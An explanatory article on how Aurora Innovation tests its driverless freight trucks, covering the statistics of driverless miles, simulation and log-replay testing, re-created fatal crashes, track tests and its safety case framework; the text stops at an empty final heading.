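# How Aurora Innovation tests its self-driving trucks in simulation, on recorded drives and on test tracks

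## Aurora's driverless trucks and why road miles alone cannot prove them safe

Aurora Innovation, based in Pittsburgh, develops self-driving technology for freight trucks. Since the spring of 2025, its trucks have carried commercial loads on public roads with no human responsible for the driving, first in Texas and later as far west as Arizona. The trucks are Class 8, the heaviest weight class on American roads. Aurora says it does most of its testing offline, on recorded drives and in artificial scenes, using a collection of tests it calls the Virtual Testing Suite. Much of the argument for testing this way is that road driving can provide only limited statistical evidence of safety.

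Aurora calls its self-driving system the Aurora Driver. The company's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), a voluntary self-assessment of a kind that the federal road-safety regulator encourages, describes the system as a combination of hardware, software and data services. Cameras, radars and lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light) observe the surroundings. Software combines their signals into a three-dimensional picture, plans a path, and steers, accelerates and brakes to follow it. The planning software learns from the behaviour of expert human drivers but must follow fixed rules, such as stopping at red lights, which Aurora calls invariants.

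Developers design each self-driving system to work in a limited set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, called its operational design domain, or ODD. Aurora expected its 2025 ODD to cover public roads in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona with speed limits from 25 to 75 mph, by day and night and in dense traffic. The software blocks autonomous driving outside the ODD, for example by ruling out routes with the wrong type of road. If a storm takes conditions outside the ODD during a trip, the truck may pull over and wait.

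### From one route to ten

Aurora began driverless service between Dallas and Houston at the end of April 2025. According to its *Second Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), the trucks at first drove only in daytime and clear weather when no human was responsible for the driving. Aurora added night driving in July and opened the 600-mile westbound route from Fort Worth to El Paso in October.

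Weather was the larger obstacle, constraining driverless operations in Texas roughly 40% of the time during 2025, according to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). A software release announced in that letter allowed the trucks to handle rain, fog and heavy wind, and extended the network to Phoenix. Aurora then validated the Dallas–Laredo route for driverless operation within six weeks of its first supervised runs there, according to its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026).

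In July 2026 Aurora (2026) launched its second generation of trucks and said its network had 10 driverless routes. That total appears to count each direction separately, since Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) lists five pairs of cities. The new trucks are International LT tractors, which the supplier Roush fits with Aurora's equipment. They have a new computer and a lidar with a range of one kilometre, up from a little over 450 metres, which gives the system about 34 seconds to react at highway speed. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reported that the fleet started on the Dallas–Houston route. On its July earnings call Aurora (2026) forecast 20 to 25 driverless trucks by the end of September and 200 by the end of the year.

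### What counts as a driverless mile

For most of this period, someone sat in the cab. In the first weeks, an observer rode in the back on some trips. Then PACCAR, which made Aurora's trucks, asked for a person in the driver's seat because the base vehicle contained certain prototype parts. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive and co-founder, agreed on 16 May 2025 to move the observer to the driver's seat, though he considered the change unnecessary for safety (Urmson, 2025, *Updating Our Driverless Operations*). He wrote that the observer would not operate the truck and that the Aurora Driver would stay responsible for every driving task, including pulling over.

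A driverless mile in Aurora's sense is therefore one for which no human is responsible for the driving, whether or not anyone is on board. Truck inspectors make a similar distinction. A specialist at the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance told the trade magazine Overdrive (*Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane*) that the legal limits on a driver's working hours would not apply to an observer in a Level 4 vehicle. Aurora classifies its system as Level 4, which means that it needs no human to take over within its ODD.

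The trucks had driven just over 6,000 driverless miles when the observer moved to the front seat. Aurora presented its July 2026 fleet as the one that would let it operate without a "partner-requested observer", so a person must have sat behind the wheel for nearly all the driverless miles before that fleet arrived. Observers who never touched the controls would not have affected the safety record, but one who stepped in even once might have prevented a collision. Aurora's stated rule is that observers do not drive, but a record of what happened in the cabs would be stronger evidence.

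The second-generation trucks have no observer, though an Aurora spokeswoman told Transport Topics that a roadside assistance specialist may sit in the back on longer routes to deal with problems such as a burst tyre. PACCAR has not changed its position. Its chief executive, Preston Feight, said in July 2026 that the company does not yet plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks (Transport Topics, *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*, 2026). Aurora wrote in reply to a Senate inquiry that its remote specialists can give a truck information or advice, for instance about an unusual road closure, but cannot drive it.

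### The mileage and collision record

Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports that the Aurora Driver passed 100,000 driverless miles in early October 2025. The total passed 250,000 in January 2026 and 370,000 in April, and reached nearly 440,000 by the end of June. Aurora also reports 5.3 million commercial miles by the end of April 2026, a figure that includes loads hauled with a human operator ready to take over. Those supervised miles are useful for development, but they are harder to interpret as evidence of driverless safety because the operator may have prevented collisions.

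Alongside the driverless count, Aurora reports "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions". This is a narrower claim than zero collisions. If a car ran into the back of an Aurora truck that was keeping to its lane, the reported figure could still be zero. Aurora itself also decides which collisions to attribute to the Driver.

Aurora bases its claim of safety on a safety case rather than on this record. It defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument starts from a top-level claim, for example that the trucks are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries have long used this method. Because a safety case covers one use in one setting, Aurora prepared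 one for the first Dallas–Houston service and closed another for the new truck and hardware before the July 2026 launch. "Closing" a case means that the company judges the argument and its evidence complete. Road miles can be part of that evidence, and how much they support the argument can be calculated.

### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose that some kind of event, such as a fatal crash, happens at a constant average rate of r per mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. The probability of driving n miles without any such event is then e^(−rn). A high rate makes a long clean run unlikely. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians usually set this probability at 5% and solve for r:

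e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This value is the 95% upper bound on the rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of driving n miles without an event would be less than 5%. For 440,000 miles, the bound is 3/440,000, or about 6.8 events per million miles. The same calculation for each of Aurora's counts shows how slowly the bound falls as the miles add up.

| Date | Driverless miles (approximate) | 95% upper bound, events per million miles |
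|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | 6,000 | 500 |
| End of June 2025 | 20,000 | 150 |
| Early October 2025 | 100,000 | 30 |
| January 2026 | 250,000 | 12 |
| April 2026 | 370,000 | 8.1 |
| End of June 2026 | 440,000 | 6.8 |

Human drivers have far fewer than 6.8 fatal events per million miles. In a presentation to the California Transportation Commission, Aurora (2026) reported 5,900 deaths in large-truck accidents in the United States in 2022. By federal estimates, large trucks covered roughly 330 billion miles that year, so there were about 1.8 deaths per 100 million truck miles, or 0.018 per million. The bound from Aurora's record is nearly 400 times higher. An average fleet with human drivers would cover 440,000 miles without a death more than 99 times in 100, and a fleet ten times as dangerous would usually do so too.

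The comparison is rough, and one difference between the figures makes Aurora look better. The national figure counts every death in a crash involving a large truck, whoever caused the crash, while Aurora's zero covers only collisions that Aurora attributes to its own system.

The best-known version of this calculation comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Based on a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to travel 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove safety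 by test driving alone and need other methods as well.

Their figure is based on deaths per mile for all human-driven motor vehicles on all American roads. Using the truck rate above instead lowers the requirement to about 170 million miles. But Aurora's trucks spend most of their time on interstates, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, so a fairer benchmark would raise the requirement again. The test also shows only that a system is no worse than average, and showing that it is better takes more miles.

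Comparing rates of less serious events takes much less driving. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate of reported crashes of all kinds at 190 per 100 million miles, and about 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show a matching rate. Aurora's driverless total was still below that at the end of June 2026, but a larger fleet would reach it quickly. Aurora says each of its trucks for the carrier Werner is running at a rate of more than 225,000 miles a year. Two hundred trucks at that pace would drive 45 million miles a year, passing 1.6 million in about two weeks and 170 million in a little under four years.

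Road miles may show fairly soon whether the trucks are safe enough when it comes to ordinary collisions, and a large fleet could drive enough miles to do the same for deaths within several years. But Aurora has to decide whether the trucks are safe enough before it puts 200 of them on the road, and the system will have changed by the time the miles have accumulated.

### Why old miles lose value

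The formula treats all n miles as trials of one system with one fixed rate. Aurora's system has changed too often to fit that description. The trucks drove their first 20,000 driverless miles on a single route, in daylight and clear weather. Later software drove at night, then in rain and fog, on new roads. The second-generation truck has a different chassis, computer and lidar. Aurora announced it three weeks after the end of June, so it can have driven few if any of the 440,000 miles.

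Restarting the mile count with each software release is probably too strict, because most of the code carries over and a new version is usually meant to be an improvement. But a small change can introduce a serious fault, and the old miles cannot show whether it did. Without the old miles, software that entered service when the total stood at 370,000 would have had only 70,000 miles of its own by the end of June, and the upper bound would be about 43 events per million miles. Counting the old miles requires separate evidence that the new version handles the old situations at least as well. Engineers can get such evidence by repeating the same tests on every release, which they cannot do with drives on public roads because no two are the same.

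A second weakness would remain even if the software never changed. Most highway miles are uneventful, and the total does not show how many were difficult. If a truck meets a particular hazard once in 10 million miles on average, the chance of meeting it in 440,000 miles is about 4%. Even a system that failed every time it met that hazard would very probably have no such failure on its record.

Aurora infers that the most dangerous situations are also the rarest, so its engineers have to produce them deliberately instead of waiting for them on the road. As soon as the company defines a new ODD, it begins simulating the scenarios it expects there, and its drivers also drive the roads manually to collect data. At launch, too, the evidence came more from testing than from driverless miles. In the May 2025 post about the observer, Urmson cited 6,000 driverless miles, and he defended the safety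 case by citing nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests.

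## How the virtual tests are built and judged

Many of Aurora's tests begin with real events on the road. Aurora (2023) described in April how one of its trucks detected a ladder in the road from more than 150 metres away and steered around it. At 65 mph, a truck covers that distance in about five seconds. The truck recorded what its sensors and software registered during the drive. Engineers can use such a recording, called a log, to test every later version of the software.

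Aurora first identifies events that could become tests. On supervised runs, human operators mark situations that the Aurora Driver could learn from, and software finds many others automatically. Aurora also flags every intervention, when an operator takes control because the truck may be heading into danger or is not behaving as designed. Aurora wrote in *Virtual Testing* (2020) that it could turn most interventions and other interesting events into tests within days. The company uses the term "virtual testing" for all its offline tests, not only simulations.

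### Tests on code and recorded drives

The simplest tests check the code itself. A unit test gives one small piece of software a known input and checks the output, for example whether a function calculates velocity correctly. An integration test checks that the piece works with the rest of the system. Aurora's engineers write both kinds as they write the code, and new code must pass all the relevant tests before it enters the main codebase. These tests catch programming mistakes early, but they cannot show whether a truck would avoid an obstacle such as a ladder on the road.

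A perception test checks whether the software would detect the ladder. Specialists label the ladder's category (road debris) and motion (stationary) in the footage. The test then runs a new version of the perception software on the same sensor data and compares its output with the labels. Some tests add up results over many objects, such as how many pedestrians the software identified correctly, while others check a single object, such as a cyclist right beside the vehicle. Aurora treats the labels as correct, so a labelling mistake could cause good software to fail or bad software to pass.

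In 2025 Aurora still drew most of its perception tests from real drives, although it had been working on realistic sensor simulation since at least 2020. Real recordings contain glare, dirt and stray reflections that are hard to simulate, but they include only objects that Aurora's vehicles have already recorded, so the rarest hazards have the fewest such tests.

The expert-driving comparison tests the planning software. Trained operators drive manually, and the software then plans its own path through the situations logged on those drives. The test measures how the plan differs from what the driver did, for example whether the Aurora Driver would have started a right turn sooner. A difference is not always a fault, because one good driver might steer around a ladder at once while another might slow down first. The result therefore depends on how much difference Aurora accepts.

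### Why a replay fails once the truck does something new

Perception tests and expert-driving comparisons are both open-loop tests, meaning the software's output doesn't change the recorded scene. In a closed-loop test, the software's decisions move a simulated truck, which changes what the truck senses next, and other road users can react to the truck.

An open loop does little harm in a perception test, because detecting a ladder does not move the truck. It becomes a problem when engineers want to know how a manoeuvre would have ended. Suppose that in the log the truck steers around the ladder at a steady 65 mph, or 29 metres per second, and a car follows 30 metres behind at the same speed. A new version of the software brakes instead, slowing by 3 metres per second every second for three seconds. It is then travelling at 20 metres per second and has fallen behind its recorded position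 by

½ × 3 × 3² = 13.5 metres.

The recorded car does not react. It is now 16.5 metres behind and closing at 9 metres per second, so if the truck holds its new speed, the replay will show a collision in less than two seconds. A real driver would probably have braked. The sensor data are also wrong, because the cameras recorded these images 13.5 metres further along the road than the truck is now.

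A replay can also hide a collision. In *Preventing fatal collisions* (2023), Aurora's chief safety officer, Nat Beuse, described a large truck that began to merge into an Aurora truck's lane too early. The Aurora truck moved over within its lane, and the two did not touch. If the other driver had noticed this movement and steered away, a replay would show the same steering even if new software never moved over. The test could then record a pass where there might have been a crash.

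The same difficulty arises when Aurora replays some interventions to find out how the Aurora Driver would have performed if the operator had not taken over. After the takeover, the log shows the results of human driving, so a simulator has to model the truck's motion and how other road users would have behaved. If the simulated drivers are too quick to give way, a necessary intervention will look unnecessary.

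### From one event to thousands of variants

Synthetic simulations, which run in artificial scenes, are closed-loop tests. Aurora built tools that extract details from a log, such as a pedestrian's walking speed, and feed them into a simulated scene. Engineers can then change the details to create variants, which Aurora calls permutations. For the ladder, they might move it to another part of the lane, speed up the truck or put a car alongside.

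Some of these simulations test decisions and others test perception. In videos that accompany Aurora's *Preventing Fatal Collisions* (2024), which concerns crashes in California, most of the scenes show other vehicles as plain blue boxes and illustrate how the truck decides what to do. One uses a separate tool that recreates the surroundings realistically to test long-range perception. To improve such scenes, Aurora had already taken on the team of Colrspace, a start-up founded by veterans of the film studio Pixar, whose software works out an object's shape and materials from photographs. If a simulator gives the planning software every vehicle's position, a pass shows that the decision was good but not that the truck would have detected the vehicles in time.

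Aurora sorts its scenarios into three classes by how often its trucks meet them:

- Common events, which it turns into simulations directly.
- Rare events, which it turns into simulations and then multiplies through permutation.
- Events its trucks have never met, which it generates artificially and then permutes.

For the last class, Aurora uses a typology from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, that sorts police-reported crashes by what led up to them. Aurora took the crash types relevant to the Dallas–Houston route and built thousands of deliberately difficult variations of them. It can also add events that its engineers consider credible but that no truck has encountered.

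Using the typology keeps Aurora from testing only what its own staff think of. But the typology consists of crashes that human drivers had, and Aurora uses the scenarios for both training and testing. Software can improve on the cases it was trained on without handling similar ones equally well. Permutations that Aurora kept out of training would be a better test, but Beuse's account does not mention any.

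### What counts as a pass

*Autonomous Vehicles* (Beuse, 2024), a set of slides for a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives an example of a passed test. The truck comes up behind a vehicle stopped in its lane. A red box shows the minimum response Aurora expects, and a blue truck shows what the Aurora Driver did. The slides also show variations in which the stopped vehicle is in a different position, cones line one or both sides, traffic passes on the left or the road curves differently.

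This is a finer measure than whether the truck crashed. A truck that brakes much too late and barely stops in time would pass a simple collision test but could fail this one. The method can also cover unavoidable crashes, because the minimum response might be to reduce the speed of impact.

How hard the test is to pass then depends on the minimum, and the slides do not explain how Aurora sets it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a comparable method in its collision tests, which measure its software against a simulated reference driver based on data about how people drive. Aurora may do something similar, but without knowing how it sets the minimum, an outsider cannot tell whether passing requires driving as well as an attentive professional or only avoiding an obvious mistake.

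### Why the number of tests does not measure coverage

Aurora was running millions of virtual tests a day by January 2020. In October 2021, Urmson wrote in *From Cars (the movie) to Self-Driving* that Aurora's simulations were as valuable as more than 50,000 trucks driving continuously. In December 2021, Aurora said it had driven the equivalent of more than 6 billion miles virtually, according to Choi in *Aurora Using Amazon Web Services To Boost Training Simulations*. It planned to triple its simulations to more than 12 million a day by the end of 2021.

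These "equivalent" figures are hard to interpret. Amazon Web Services (2021), which supplies Aurora's computing, reported that the Aurora Driver made nearly 2.3 million simulated left turns across traffic before it attempted one on a road. It equated those turns to 20,000 hours of driving, or about 31 seconds each. Urmson's figure implies much more driving time per simulation. Fifty thousand trucks driving day and night would cover 1.2 million hours a day, and Aurora was then running roughly 4 million simulations a day, so each would have to count as about 18 minutes of driving. Neither source explains its conversion, and the two estimates probably use different methods.

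Even an exact count would not show what share of possible situations Aurora had tested. Suppose a scenario has ten details that matter, such as speeds, distances and the width of the shoulder, and engineers try five values for each. That makes 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations, which would take most of a day to run at 12 million simulations a day. Three more details would raise the total for that one scenario to 1.2 billion combinations and the time to more than three months. Engineers therefore have to choose which combinations to run, and they may learn more from a few well-chosen ones than from millions that are nearly identical.

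Repeating simulations will not uncover a hazard that nobody has put into the simulator. Aurora gives the example of a developer who had never considered that a truck might carry something as large as a wind-turbine blade. A million simulations of ordinary trailers would not have revealed that gap. Aurora's trucks have since encountered such loads.

Simulated miles cannot simply replace road miles in the statistical formula for a clean record, because the formula assumes that hazards occur at their natural rate, and in simulation engineers decide how often hazards occur. A better measure of coverage would be what share of known hazards Aurora has tested, over what range of conditions, and how often the software failed.

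### Re-creating fatal crashes

Aurora's most specific published results come from simulations of real crashes. The company used available data to re-create fatal collisions between 2018 and 2022 that involved human-driven Class 8 trucks on the Dallas–Houston route. According to Beuse, the Aurora Driver could have been driving the vehicle whose actions began the crash in 29 of them. In simulation, it avoided all 29. Aurora then varied the vehicles' speeds and positions and reported consistently strong results, but did not give a pass rate.

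Axios' *How Dallas became the proving ground for autonomous trucks* reports that Aurora had studied 32 crashes in all. Axios later added a note clarifying that 29 of them were relevant to the company's operations, so the result is 29 out of 29 relevant crashes, not 32 out of 32. The two accounts are consistent if the other three were crashes that an Aurora truck could not have started, or that happened in conditions where it would not drive, but neither account describes those three.

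Twenty-nine crashes is also a small sample. If the software failed in one such crash out of every ten, it would still avoid all 29 about 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). It is also unclear whether the initiating vehicle was always a truck. In one published example, the Aurora Driver detects the danger from far away and stops before hitting a truck, so it may have taken the place of a car.

In 2024 Aurora did a similar exercise with 14 fatal crashes on Interstate 5 in Sacramento County, California, also from 2018 to 2022. This time it put the Aurora Driver in various positions, including that of a vehicle reacting to someone else's mistake. Aurora concluded that the Aurora Driver would not have caused any of the fatal collisions. This conclusion is weaker than the earlier one because a truck that causes no crashes may still be unable to avoid a crash that another driver causes.

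Aurora noted that it had varied details from the police reports it used, so its scenarios could differ from the original crashes. In one case, a car had hit a pedestrian who was attending to a broken-down vehicle. Aurora made the scene harder by having its truck join the highway from a ramp while negotiating a merge with another vehicle. Such variations help find weaknesses, but they are not evidence of what would have happened in the original crash. Aurora published the exercise while California was considering whether to allow autonomous trucks, and used it to argue for allowing them.

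Aurora had better data on a collision in July 2026, because one of its own trucks was involved. An experienced operator was driving the truck manually on a frontage road in Fort Worth when another vehicle ran a red light and hit it. The truck's light had been green for more than 25 seconds. Nobody reported serious injuries. On Aurora's earnings call later that month, Urmson said a log review and a simulation had confirmed that the Aurora Driver perceived the other vehicle nearly six seconds before the impact and would have slowed to avoid it.

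The log contains what the sensors recorded, so it can support the first part of that claim quite directly, but the second part depends on the simulation. Detecting a car is easier than predicting that it will not stop, and Urmson did not say how long before the impact the software would have begun to slow down. This is also a single case that Aurora chose to publicise. Even so, it tests how the truck responds to another driver's mistake, which the 29 Texas crashes do not.

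### How Waymo separated causing a crash from responding to one

Waymo published a much fuller study of this kind two years before Aurora's. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. It left out crashes with missing records, crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, and roles that Waymo's cars could not have filled, such as motorcycles and heavy trucks. In the remaining 72 crashes, the study replaced the human drivers one at a time, either the "initiator", who made the first unexpected move, or the "responder", who had to react to it.

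| Crashes | Role of the automated system | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beuse, Dallas–Houston | Initiator | 29 | 29 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Scanlon and colleagues, Chandler | Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Scanlon and colleagues, Chandler | Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

The initiator's role is easier because an initiator can often avoid the crash by driving normally, such as by staying in its lane or stopping at a red light, while a responder may have only a moment to act. Waymo's software did not need to brake hard or swerve in any of the 52 initiator simulations. In the four responder crashes that became less severe, another vehicle turned left across the path of Waymo's car, and in the three that were unchanged, a vehicle hit it from behind. Waymo's *Replaying real life* attributes the three unchanged outcomes to the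 lack of any real opportunity to respond. Aurora's perfect score in Texas is therefore about what one would expect from competent software in the easier role, and it cannot show how well the trucks respond when someone else makes the mistake.

Waymo also took precautions that Beuse does not describe. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing which company had requested the work or why. For the responder tests, Waymo timed its simulated car's approach so that it would end in a collision if nobody reacted. Otherwise, a car that kept to the speed limit might have missed the crash just by arriving later. The other driver in these simulations took no evasive action, which made the test harder. Scanlon and colleagues ran each case five times and reported the worst result.

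These precautions did not remove the uncertainty in the crash data. Police reports rarely give exact speeds and positions, and the simulations mostly left out the surrounding traffic, which might have blocked the car's view. Some of the avoided collisions at intersections were near misses, and slightly different speeds or sensor readings could have turned them into crashes. Aurora's simulations also relied on whatever crash data were available, and the figure of 29 out of 29 comes with no margin of error.

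Scanlon and colleagues also warned that crashes caused by people cannot reveal all the ways an automated system might cause a crash. An automated truck might mistake a reflection for an obstacle and brake sharply on a clear highway, and the car behind might hit it. A set of past crashes could easily contain no such case, because drowsy or drunk drivers fail in other ways. Aurora has to look for these failures through hazard analysis, its other simulations, and driving on tracks and roads.

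## Track tests and the route from a test result to the safety case

On a closed track, Aurora can stage events that would be too dangerous on a highway and repeat them under nearly the same conditions. Simulation offers the same control, but a track test uses a real truck, which has to detect physical objects and brake to a stop. Aurora uses tracks to evaluate the Aurora Driver, to collect data on things its trucks rarely encounter on the road, and to "ground" its simulated scenarios in physical measurements.

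Aurora has access to several test sites and runs each test at the one that best represents the relevant part of the ODD. Tracks with several lanes and room for high speeds suit tests of ordinary highway driving, while those with traffic lights and surface streets suit tests at intersections, including encounters with pedestrians.

### Pedestrians standing, crouching and lying in the lane

Pedestrians are rare on the highways where Aurora's trucks do most of their driving. Aurora sorts the pedestrians its trucks have encountered by position (off the road, near a vehicle on the shoulder, or in the lane) and by posture (standing, crouching or lying down). People lying down are harder to see than people standing, and the trucks encounter them less often. Aurora's chart of these encounters includes a category with no examples from public roads, which appears to be people lying in the lane.

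Aurora fills this gap on the track by recording pedestrians lying parallel, perpendicular or diagonal to the lane. It does not say whether it uses people or dummies, which matters because a dummy may reflect laser light and radio waves differently from a person. Aurora presents these recordings mainly as training data. Engineers could also use some of them for perception tests if they kept those out of training.

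### Checking a simulated truck against a real one

A truck that brakes steadily from speed v at a deceleration of a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. Suppose a simulator assumes that a loaded truck slows by 3 metres per second every second. From 65 mph, or 29 metres per second, it stops in

29² / (2 × 3) ≈ 140 metres.

If a person is lying 145 metres ahead when the brakes take hold, the simulated truck stops about 5 metres short and passes the test. Now suppose the real truck manages only 2.7 metres per second every second, 10% less. It needs 156 metres, so it reaches the person at

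√(29² − 2 × 2.7 × 145) ≈ 7.6 metres per second, or about 17 mph.

A few braking runs on a track, with different loads and road surfaces, would reveal this error, but repeating the simulation would not, because every run would use the same wrong figure. Aurora's safety report supports the claim that Aurora makes such checks, but it does not compare track measurements with simulated ones, so readers cannot tell from it how closely the two agree.

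Each track test run takes a truck, a crew and time on the track, which limits how many runs are practical. If runs of one test were independent, 59 without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049). Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, for that test alone. Track tests are therefore better for finding large faults and correcting the simulator than for measuring rare failures.

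### What supervised driving adds

Tracks and simulators don't show how the public will behave around the truck. Aurora gives the example of merging, when other drivers have to understand what the truck is about to do. On development runs, a licensed truck driver sits at the wheel ready to take over, while a co-pilot monitors what the software perceives on a laptop and adds notes to the log. Aurora also stages some events on public roads. In late 2023, it worked with police from Frisco, Texas, who carried out mock traffic stops on Interstate 45 to test how its trucks recognise and respond to emergency vehicles, according to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2024).

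Aurora's *Second Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2023) reported no "safety-critical interventions" in more than 100,000 miles of supervised driving on the Dallas–Houston route that year. Even if that count is right, the true rate could be as high as about 30 per million miles. The count also depends on how Aurora decides which interventions are safety-critical, and the letter does not explain this.

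Some of Aurora's road figures depend partly on simulation. Its Autonomy Performance Indicator is the share of miles on the launch route that trucks drove without needing help on site. Aurora also counts miles on which a truck received help if its analysis, "including simulation", shows that the Aurora Driver did not need it. An error in the simulator could therefore raise a figure that appears to come from road driving alone. The indicator measures commercial performance more than safety, since a flat tyre lowers it.

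### How Aurora organises its safety case

Results from all these tests feed into Aurora's safety cases, each of which it builds from a master set of claims called the Safety Case Framework. The top claim rests on five principles, and Beuse gave the number of claims under each in his 2024 slides:

| Principle | What Aurora has to show | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation | 239 |
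| Fail-safe | It is acceptably safe when something breaks | 45 |
| Continuously improving | Aurora evaluates and corrects potential safety problems | 57 |
| Resilient | The vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | 79 |
| Trustworthy | The company itself is trustworthy | 40 |
| Total | | 460 |

Just over half the claims come under "Proficient", where most evidence about driving belongs. The others cover matters such as cybersecurity and the company's safety culture, which driving tests can address only partly or not at all. One claim about braking may matter more than several about paperwork, so the number of claims doesn't measure their importance.

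In *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021), Aurora distinguishes product evidence from process evidence. Product evidence includes technical specifications, test plans and test results. Process evidence shows that Aurora produced the product evidence systematically, with enough rigour, review and independence. For a braking test, the stopping distances would be product evidence. A calibration record for the instruments would be process evidence, and without it a reader would have little reason to trust the distances.

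For each use, Aurora selects the claims that apply, which it calls tailoring. *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023) explains that claims about hiring and training operators no longer apply when the operator leaves the truck. Other claims are added, such as the claim that the truck can bring itself to a safe stop after a fault. Aurora (2022) counted about 200 claims for public roads with an operator, almost 500 without one, and about 550 when a customer owns and runs the trucks. For track tests with an operator on board, Aurora uses safety checklists instead of a full safety case. It does make a separate safety case for a track run with nobody in control, such as the ride it gave Barack Obama in a driverless minivan at its Pittsburgh proving grounds.

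Tailoring also lets Aurora reuse evidence when it adds a route. Its engineers analyse how the new route differs from existing ones and add tests for the differences. This avoids repeating thousands of tests on identical stretches of interstate, and helps explain how Aurora validated the Dallas–Laredo route in six weeks. But it works only if the engineers recognise every difference that matters, because they wouldn't know to add a test for, say, an unusual ramp layout they had overlooked.

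### Following one claim from test to decision

The table below shows how the parts connect, using the example claim that a truck responds safely to a pedestrian in its lane. The first two rows use Aurora's wording. The other rows are illustrative, because Aurora has published only the top four levels of its framework.

| Level | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | "Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads" | Aurora's wording |
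| Principle | "The self-driving vehicle is acceptably safe during nominal operation" | Aurora's wording |
| Sub-claim | The truck responds safely to a pedestrian in its lane | Illustrative |
| Requirement | At night and at 65 mph, the truck detects an adult lying in its lane in time to avoid contact | Illustrative |
| Test results | Labelled track recordings, simulated variants, braking runs and supervised miles | Illustrative |

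Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* (January 2025) describes how the company closes a claim. A team first writes a "definition of done", which sets out what evidence would satisfy the claim. In the pedestrian example, it might specify a detection distance and the postures, clothing and lighting that the tests must cover. Setting this standard early makes it harder to lower once the results are in.

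Teams from across the company then assemble the evidence, each kind of which would test a different part of the pedestrian claim. Track recordings would show whether the sensors and software detect a person on the ground, simulations would vary the speed and surrounding traffic, and braking runs would check the stopping distance. Supervised miles would include few or no people lying in the lane, but they could show whether the truck also brakes for torn tyres and other harmless debris that resembles a person.

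Aurora's Safety Case Leads assess the evidence and can ask for more. If the evidence meets the definition of done, they close the claim. If the truck fails a requirement, Aurora identifies the resulting risk and then resolves it, mitigates it or accepts it. For example, if the truck detected the person too late in heavy rain, engineers could resolve the problem by improving the software and repeating the tests, or Aurora could mitigate it by making the truck drive more slowly in rain. Aurora already mitigates the risk from ice by not sending trucks out on icy roads, which the Aurora Driver was not designed for as of 2025.

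### Who can accept a remaining risk

Aurora's Safety Review Board, a group of the company's own senior leaders, has the power to accept a risk. The board can approve, restrict or postpone an operation. It also reviews every release decision, alongside separate analyses of commercial performance and of business and legal matters. Urmson, as chief executive, has ultimate responsibility for safety.

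A closed safety case therefore does not necessarily mean that the truck passed every test. Aurora requires a closed case before driverless operation, but its procedure allows the Safety Review Board to accept a risk that testing has exposed. No vehicle is free of risk, so somebody has to decide how much is tolerable, and a formal decision by named executives is better than leaving a failed test in an engineer's files. But those executives also run a company that has announced launch dates to investors. An outside Safety Advisory Board meets Aurora monthly and offers its views, but Aurora does not describe it as having a vote on releases. The public documents do not list the risks that the Safety Review Board has accepted, so outsiders cannot judge whether it has used this power sparingly.

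### What the readiness measure counts

In 2022 Aurora introduced the Autonomy Readiness Measure to track progress towards closing the Dallas–Houston safety case. The measure rose from 44% in the first quarter of 2023 to 93% in mid-January 2024. Aurora expected the last 7% to involve the Aurora Driver and the truck together, which meant waiting for manufacturers to deliver suitable trucks. The measure reached 97% at the end of October 2024 and 99% at the end of January 2025, according to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025). Aurora's *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reported 100% in April, the month driverless service began.

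Aurora defines the measure as "a weighted measure of completeness across all claims". The 93% score therefore described how much of the work was done, not how safe the truck was or how often it handled situations correctly. Some claims count for more than others and Aurora has not published the weights, so 93% did not necessarily mean that Aurora had closed 428 of the 460 claims. The unfinished 7% could have included minor documents or a brake system on which the whole argument depended. Aurora closed the case when the measure reached 100%, but the quality of the argument was still left for others to assess.

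Kodiak, another developer of driverless trucks, reported in September 2026 that its long-haul safety case was 93% complete, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). The match with Aurora's earlier figure means little, because each company writes its own claims and decides how to count them.

### How much weight simulation carries

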